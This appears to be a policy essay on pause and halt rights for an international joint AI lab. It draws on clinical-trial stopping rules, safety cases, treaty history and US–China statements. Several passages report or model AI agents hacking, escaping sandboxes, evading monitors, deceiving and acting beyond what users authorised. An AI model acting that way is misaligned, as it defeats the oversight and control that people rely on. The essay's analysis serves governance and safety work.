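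Anthropic restarted in stages, resuming its hacking evaluations while some riskier training environments stayed paused. The new safeguards for evaluations include a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that the company restarted before it had finished investigating the incidents. Restarting that early can be reasonable if the new controls would contain the fault whatever its cause, but it is harder to defend if the investigation might show that the controls don't work.

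A partial restart makes the rest of the pause less disruptive, just as a narrow halt is less disruptive than a broad one. Members could vote on each part separately, starting with work in which models have no tools or internet access. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes features of OpenAI's central off switch that would help with restarting in parts. Each research job at OpenAI has its own identifier, and any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. If the control system fails, requests to the models remain blocked until it recovers.

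A pause can also end without the same run resuming. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the September pause, after tests found more deception and more actions beyond what users had authorised. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI still hopes to train future models from the same base. A joint lab could likewise go back to a version from before the fault appeared and ask members to approve a new plan. Supporters would lose some time but keep most of the work.

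### Who judges, and by when

Company staff made these decisions to restart, and outsiders had little chance to check them beforehand. OpenAI announced its October restart three weeks after it happened. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nine governments would have less reason to trust each other's assurances, so outside reviewers should test the repairs before the vote to end a pause.

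OpenAI's guidelines do include checks within the company. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team writes a dissent looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new weakness might invalidate the case, the company has to start a plan for pausing every run that relies on it.

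Giving three reviewers a veto each is not obviously better than requiring six votes out of nine. If each reviewer judges correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, both rules approve about 3% of unsafe runs. But the three reviewers approve only 34% of safe runs, while the nine approve 73%. Thezvi would like more people to have a veto, including the board and technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. That would catch more mistakes, but in a joint lab it would also make a pause harder to end. The written dissent is easier to copy, because it improves the evidence without giving anyone another veto.

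The reviewers need a deadline too, and US drug regulation shows how to set one without forcing a restart. When the Food and Drug Administration stops a clinical trial, it has to respond within 30 days after the company answers all its concerns. If the agency is late, the trial still can't resume until the agency agrees. In the joint lab, the review period could begin when supporters of a run submit a complete file, and the reviewers would have to approve the run or list what was missing before the period ended.

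### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Before they see any evidence, medical researchers often decide how strong it must be. A large trial usually has a data monitoring committee, a group of independent doctors and statisticians who examine interim results that the trial's own staff can't see. The researchers decide in advance when the committee will review the results and what result would justify stopping the trial.

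Each extra look at a trial's data raises the risk of a false positive. If a treatment has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level wrongly finds one 5% of the time, and five tests spread evenly over the trial wrongly find one about 14% of the time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a common correction, requires much stronger evidence early on. With five looks, stopping at the first requires a result that would occur by chance in about one in 200,000 trials. The threshold loosens to 0.8% at the third look and 4.1% at the last.

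Researchers can also require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The Women's Health Initiative, a US study that gave hormones or a placebo to more than 16,000 women, allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring a benefit but a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a given harm. It stopped in 2002, about three years early, after the results for breast cancer crossed the boundary for harm. This is similar to making it easier to pause training than to approve deployment, except that the researchers chose both standards before they knew the results.

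The lab's members could agree to resume training if agents fail to escape from a repaired sandbox in 1,000 attempts. If the true chance of escape is one in 1,000 per attempt, the sandbox will pass this test 37% of the time. If staff can run the test up to five times and report only the best result, it will pass 90% of the time. The rule should therefore count every attempt from every run. If agents never escape in 1,000 attempts, members can be 95% confident only that the chance of escape is below about 0.3% per attempt. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 attempts without an escape.

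Repeated votes also make an unsafe run more likely to pass. Under the six-vote rule, an unsafe run has a 2.5% chance of passing any one vote, but a 26% chance of passing at least one of twelve monthly votes. Members should vote again only after the lab has repaired something or obtained new evidence.

Trials also show the risk of a partial restart. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested three drugs of a kind many doctors already prescribed to steady the heartbeat after a heart attack. Researchers stopped two of them in 1989, and a full count later found 63 deaths among patients taking those two and 26 in a placebo group of nearly the same size. The researchers had reason to treat the third drug separately and kept testing it, but they stopped that too in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 patients taking it had died, compared with three on placebo.

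Reviewers can disagree about the same case. In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its Covid vaccine trials worldwide after a British participant fell ill. The British trial resumed after six days, and the American one after almost seven weeks. A joint lab with several national regulators could face a similar gap, so it should decide beforehand whose approval is required to end a pause.

Boundaries like these work best for things a lab can count, such as escapes and missed alerts. A lab may have only one run of its kind, and the disaster it fears may never have happened before, whereas a clinical trial compares thousands of patients with a similar untreated group.

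### What a safety case can show

For dangers that are harder to count, the lab would need a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case covers only a stated setting, so the lab wouldn't have to show that the model is safe in every use. It could limit its case to arguing that the run is safe to continue for 30 days, without internet access and with the monitors on.

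Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking out of its sandbox in those 30 days, the monitors notice a breakout 90% of the time, and the off switch then works in time 95% of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance of an unstopped escape is about 0.15%. That is low enough if an unsafe run is 100 times as harmful as a wrongly stopped one, but not if it is 1,000 times as harmful, because the limit is then about 0.1%.

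The weak point is the assumption that breaking out and avoiding the monitors are independent. An agent clever enough to break out might also know how to avoid the monitors, and the risk would then be close to 1%. This worry is realistic, because METR and Redwood found one weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI searched before the October restart and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out routes that take more effort.

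Evidence about how a model will behave is even weaker. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not indicate misalignment as severe as its models showed in the hacking incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking task that the model can't solve without breaking the rules. But a safety case written before the incidents might have cited the earlier audits as evidence of safety. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that there "isn't any settled science" for developing AI safely.

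Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let development continue, so he expects them to approve dangerous models. They might also favour some companies over others. He would start slowing AI development now, for example by barring companies from using a model for AI research until it is six months old. He accepts that safety cases could also make a pause last too long, which might let an adversary get ahead.

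Hastings-Woodhouse has similar doubts about safety cases but expects them to lead to more pauses. Which view is right for a joint lab depends largely on whether a pause ends or continues by default. If a pause lapses unless members extend it, a weak safety case does little harm to supporters of the training run, because the run restarts when opponents can't find enough votes for an extension. If a pause lasts until six members accept a safety case, and nobody can write a sound one, the run stays stopped unless governments lower their standards.

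A limited restart is easier to justify than a full one under either default. Members could approve an offline run with a fixed end date based on a modest claim, then require a stronger case before restoring tools or internet access. They would still have to trust evidence about the sandbox and the monitors, but they wouldn't have to claim to know how the model would behave without those safeguards.

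## Whether halt rights attract or deter member states

Governments would weigh these rules before they agreed to join a lab. A halt right lets a new member stop work it fears, but it also exposes that member to halts by everyone else. A state should join if:

benefit of membership + value of its own halt right − expected cost of others' halts > value of staying out

The benefits of joining include access to the lab's models, a share of any profits and a vote. The value of staying out is whatever the state could get otherwise, for example by running its own programme or buying AI services from companies.

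The table applies this to two invented states, in arbitrary units.

| | State without a frontier programme | Leading AI state |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of membership | 20 | 100 |
| Value of staying out | 30 | 90 |
| Own halt right, others' halts (no time limit) | +30, −5 | +5, −20 |
| Own halt right, others' halts (time-limited) | +15, −2 | +5, −8 |
| Total without halt rights | 20, so it stays out | 100, so it joins |
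| Total with unlimited halt rights | 45, so it joins | 85, so it stays out |
| Total with time-limited halt rights | 33, so it joins | 97, so it joins |

The leading state gains little from its own halt right because it runs the lab day to day and could usually stop the work anyway. It loses more from other members' halts because it has a lead to protect. A state without a programme has no lead to lose and may have no other way to stop work it fears.

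Time limits bring both states in only if they can weaken the rights enough for the leading state while keeping them strong enough for the other. Suppose a time limit reduces the benefits and drawbacks of all the unlimited rights by the same proportion. Both states then join if the limited rights keep between 40% and 67% of their full effect. If staying out were worth 95 to the leading state instead of 90, it would accept no more than a third of the full effect. The other state needs at least 40%, so no time limit would suit both.

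The example also assumes that the states can't pay each other. With unlimited halt rights, the smaller state is 15 better off inside the lab and the leading state is 5 worse off, so a payment of between 5 and 15 from the smaller state to the leading state would bring both in. Time limits don't change the states' combined total of 130, but they remove the need for a payment, which governments might find hard to agree on.

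The value of staying out can also change once the lab exists. If the lab's success would leave the smaller state dependent on others, staying out might be worth only 15, and the state would join without any halt right. If the lab's caution would also protect outsiders, staying out might be worth more than before. A small state therefore has the most leverage to demand a halt right while the others still cannot proceed without it.

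Seven states launched EFAI without any reported right to halt its projects. But they probably expect little danger from its work, so the right would be worth little to them.

### Theories of treaty design

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, conjecture that states want more individual control over an international institution when they are less certain about the consequences of cooperating. A government that can't predict what a model will do has good reason to want a veto or a halt right before it commits. But its partners face the same uncertainty, so they may also use their rights more often. The conjecture explains why governments would ask for halt rights, but it gives less support to the idea that granting them would attract more members.

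They also conjecture that each member's control falls as membership grows, and that states which contribute more get more control. Both patterns would count against giving every member of a large lab an equal right to halt training.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that agree to keep trade barriers low but can't foresee the pressure they will face at home. An escape clause lets a government break its promise temporarily if it accepts a penalty fixed in advance. The clause makes the agreement easier to reach and more durable, because a government under pressure can accept the penalty and stay in the treaty. If the penalty is too light, governments use the clause constantly and gain little from cooperating, while too heavy a penalty leads them to abandon the agreement.

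This supports charging a moderate fee for a halt, but the comparison is imperfect because a member that halts a training run stops everyone's work, while a country that uses an escape clause suspends its own obligations and its partners continue to trade. An opt-out is closer to an escape clause, and would deter a leading state less than a right to halt would.

In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) collected the voting rules of more than 200 intergovernmental organisations. They argue that founders balance their control over an organisation against its members' compliance and its ability to respond to events. Their data can be used to compare the rules states have chosen, but can't show which states stayed away because of a rule, or which organisations were never formed because the founders couldn't agree on one.

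### The veto in the Security Council

The founding of the United Nations is the best-known case in which powerful states made a blocking right their condition for joining. American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted a plan for the organisation at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, between August and October 1944. They agreed that the permanent members of the Security Council should have a veto over important decisions, but disagreed about whether a permanent member could use it in a dispute to which it was a party. The Soviet Union insisted that permanent members could. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland, and it expected to be in a minority again.

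Stalin, Roosevelt and Churchill settled most of the question of the Security Council veto at Yalta in February 1945. A permanent member would have to abstain when the Council voted on the peaceful settlement of a dispute in which that member was involved. It could still veto sanctions or military action, including action against itself. No permanent member could veto a procedural decision.

Fifty countries then met in San Francisco to write the UN Charter, and many of the smaller ones objected to the veto. Australia proposed removing it from the peaceful settlement of disputes. The Soviet delegation argued that the veto also allowed a permanent member to stop the Council from even discussing a dispute, but Stalin dropped the demand in June. The four sponsoring governments told the conference that the permanent members couldn't be expected to act on decisions they had opposed. The American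 senator Tom Connally warned the delegates that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and he tore up a copy. Australia's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

The United States wanted a veto in the UN Security Council as much as the Soviet Union did. The Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations, and in 1944 Secretary of State Cordell Hull told senators that the veto was in the plan for the UN mainly for America's sake. The Senate approved the UN Charter in 1945 by 89 votes to 2. The US first used its veto in 1970, which shows that a state can insist on a right and then not use it for 25 years.

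A veto isn't always enough to make a state join. The League of Nations Council generally needed unanimity, so the US would have had a veto, but the Senate still rejected membership. Many senators objected to the obligation to defend other members.

The smaller states joined the UN although they had no veto and would suffer from other countries' vetoes. They won a promise that the members would later consider holding a conference to review the Charter, but the conference never took place. They accepted these terms because an organisation without the US or the Soviet Union would have been worth much less to them. This suggests that a joint lab would need to give a halt right only to states that it couldn't do without and that would otherwise refuse to join.

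The most powerful states insisted on the veto because it protected them from collective action. In the worked example, the weaker state is the one that needs a halt right. Such a right would let small members interrupt work that a leading AI state wanted, so the leading state would have more to fear from it. That state might welcome a veto over new steps and still refuse to let others stop a run already under way.

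### The Baruch Plan

A year after the San Francisco conference, the US proposed an international body with no veto over punishment. The proposal started as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written by an American committee for the government. Under the report's plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. It would spread the plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants of their own. The report didn't propose any automatic punishment.

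Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the US plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations, and Baruch added a ban on vetoes for violators. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The US would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

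Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the Security Council would keep its veto over enforcement. In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that no state could veto inspectors' daily work, but the Soviet Union still wanted a veto over punishment. The Commission approved the American plan at the end of the month by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948, and it never took effect.

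On one reading, the US lost Soviet consent by refusing to allow a veto over punishment. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original report, thought Baruch's language on punishment added nothing useful and would almost certainly prevent Soviet acceptance. If a major power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war under any voting rule, so on this reading Baruch gave up a chance of agreement for a power that nobody could safely have used.

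But there are other explanations, and together they are probably stronger:

- Stalin wanted a bomb of his own. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor began working on 25 December 1946, days before the Commission voted.
- Foreign inspectors and managers would have had access to Soviet mines and factories, which the government kept secret for reasons that went well beyond nuclear weapons.
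- The US would have kept its bombs during the transition, and its scientists would have kept their knowledge afterwards. It even tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the talks were going on.
- An authority that decided by majority would usually have had a majority friendly to the US, as the vote in December showed.

A veto over punishment would have eased the Soviet Union's fear of hostile majorities, but it would not have changed the inspections. It would also have done little to make membership more attractive to the Soviet Union than building its own bomb, which it first tested three years later, in August 1949. Truman, for his part, didn't want to give up American weapons before he was sure that nobody else could build them. Even a treaty with the veto might therefore have failed, in Moscow or in the US Senate.

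The order in which states make concessions may matter as much to a joint lab as the voting rule. A state that is behind would have to stop its own programme and admit inspectors at the start, while the leading state kept its models and experience. A halt right can reassure the weaker state about what the lab will do next, but it doesn't restore the programme that state has stopped.

### Kill switches against American defection

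The kill switches in MacAskill's plan would make joining safer for founders who fear an American seizure of the data centres.

The joining condition can be used to estimate what such a switch could be worth to a partner. Suppose staying out is worth 30 to the partner, membership is worth 50 if the US keeps its promises and −70 if the US seizes the project, and the chance of a seizure is 25%. Membership is then worth 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 70, or 20, so the partner would stay out. A switch that was certain to prevent a seizure would raise the value of membership to 50, a gain of 30. A switch that prevented only half of all seizures would raise it to 35, a gain of 15. If other members' switches then lowered that 35 by 5, membership would be worth the same as staying out, and the partner would be indifferent about joining.

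A time limit would remove most of this protection, because a government that had seized the data centres could wait for the halt to expire. An ordinary safety halt can end after a week because the members have had time to run their tests. The compromise that brought both states into the lab in the worked example therefore works for safety halts but not for MacAskill's purpose.

The lab could let any one member order a short safety halt but require, say, four founders to order a permanent shutdown, which would be lawful only after a seizure. The higher threshold for a shutdown would do little harm, because all eight partners would notice if American troops or officials seized a data centre, whereas only one might notice a subtle fault in a model. It would also reduce the risk to the US that one hostile government could shut the lab permanently.

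The switches might not work when partners needed them. The US would have half of the computing capacity on its own territory and could disconnect the switches there before acting against its partners. The partners could still shut down the other half, and dividing the encrypted weights among the founders would help unless the US had secretly kept a full copy.

MacAskill gives several reasons for the US to accept these limits. Its partners would share the costs, supply skilled engineers and secure its access to chips and chipmaking machines. They could also threaten to withhold that equipment, close their markets to American AI or start their own programme. In the example, if these threats lowered the value of staying out from 90 to 80, the leading state would join even with unlimited halt rights, because joining on those terms is worth 85 to it. He expects the other governments to bargain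 better if they form a coalition before they approach the US.

He thinks the threats might not have to be very credible, because the US would still control most of what happened and the demands on it would not be onerous. The voting rules support this, since the US would win most votes alone, but the kill switches don't if they would let any of eight foreign leaders shut down the most valuable industrial project in the world. He also says Washington would give up much more if it believed an intelligence explosion, in which AI very rapidly improves AI, was close. But the same belief would make the US more afraid of losing time, so it isn't clear that it would tolerate the switches more easily.

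The early history of Intelsat suggests what the US might accept. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements of 1964, which gave the US 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed it would keep at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed the votes of the US plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan held only 8.5% between them, so at least some European members had to agree. For some important decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

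This was a time-limited blocking right, and both the leading state and its weaker partners accepted it. But the Europeans had little choice, because they had considered threatening to build a rival system and concluded that their technology wasn't good enough. They also got a commitment to renegotiate, and from 1973 the new agreement capped the American vote at 40%. According to Forethought, the US depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites, so those allies might win better terms today. A delay to a satellite contract also did much less harm than a halt might do in a close race for AGI.

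### The United States and China in late 2026

Neither government has taken a public position on halt rights in a joint lab, but their leaders' statements in late 2026 about slowing AI give some idea of how they would view such rights.

In September, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and for international cooperation, including with China. He also wanted the US to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. President Trump played down the idea of a slowdown, saying that the US was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). China's foreign ministry replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*). The state-run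 Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" for limiting China's progress (quoted in NDTV Profit, *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*).

The Chinese objection resembles one of the Soviet objections of 1946. Under a slowdown combined with chip restrictions, the country that is behind would have to accept limits while the leader kept its advantage. But China hasn't rejected safety measures as such. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said at the White House on 24 September that AI should always remain under human control, while Trump had written earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

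The two governments agreed to hold regular talks. Before the leaders met again in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). A government warned through such a channel can ask questions, but it has no power to stop anything in the other country.

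At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI, and would not allow it (Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, but it does not mention a pause. Three days earlier, the US had tightened its chip restrictions again, this time to cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

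Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Each side promised only to restrain its own forces, which is much easier to accept than giving another government the right to stop its work.

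Judging by these statements, the US looks like the leading state in the example, which values staying out highly and strongly dislikes halts called by others. A time limit would make those halts less damaging to the US, but it might not satisfy a president who objects to foreign control in principle. A veto over new steps, which the US would hold anyway under MacAskill's plan, would suit it much better.

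The administration's own claims, though, weaken the argument that a short halt would be dangerous. According to AsiaOne, Bessent thinks China's efforts to make its own advanced chips are "probably many years behind". If he is right and the restrictions work, a rival is unlikely to overtake a US-led lab in a week. But Castillo and Chan write that Chinese models are already as capable as American ones by some measures. If so, the lead is small and even a few weeks could matter.

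China's position is less clear because its frontier programme makes staying out valuable, yet it would gain more than any small state from a right to halt a lab that included the US. For the same reason, the US would be least willing to give China that right. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding members because he presumes that the US would refuse to include it, and invites it to join later without a kill switch. China would then have to limit its own training under rules that the US could enforce with its partners' votes, but it could not stop the lab. Those terms are worse than the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected, because that plan denied the veto to everyone.

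If China stays outside, each halt hurts the US more because a rival keeps working. Bringing China in would reduce that harm but add a member whose halts the US would distrust. The two governments could avoid part of this problem by agreeing that a halt in the joint lab would trigger a matching pause in China, with inspections on both sides. That would require far more trust than they have shown. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI from the November summit, but no major breakthrough.

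American policy could also change. Trump has about two years left in office, and some members of Congress want much stricter limits than any joint lab would impose. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. A government that shared her view would highly value its own right to stop the lab, and might accept its partners' halts in exchange.
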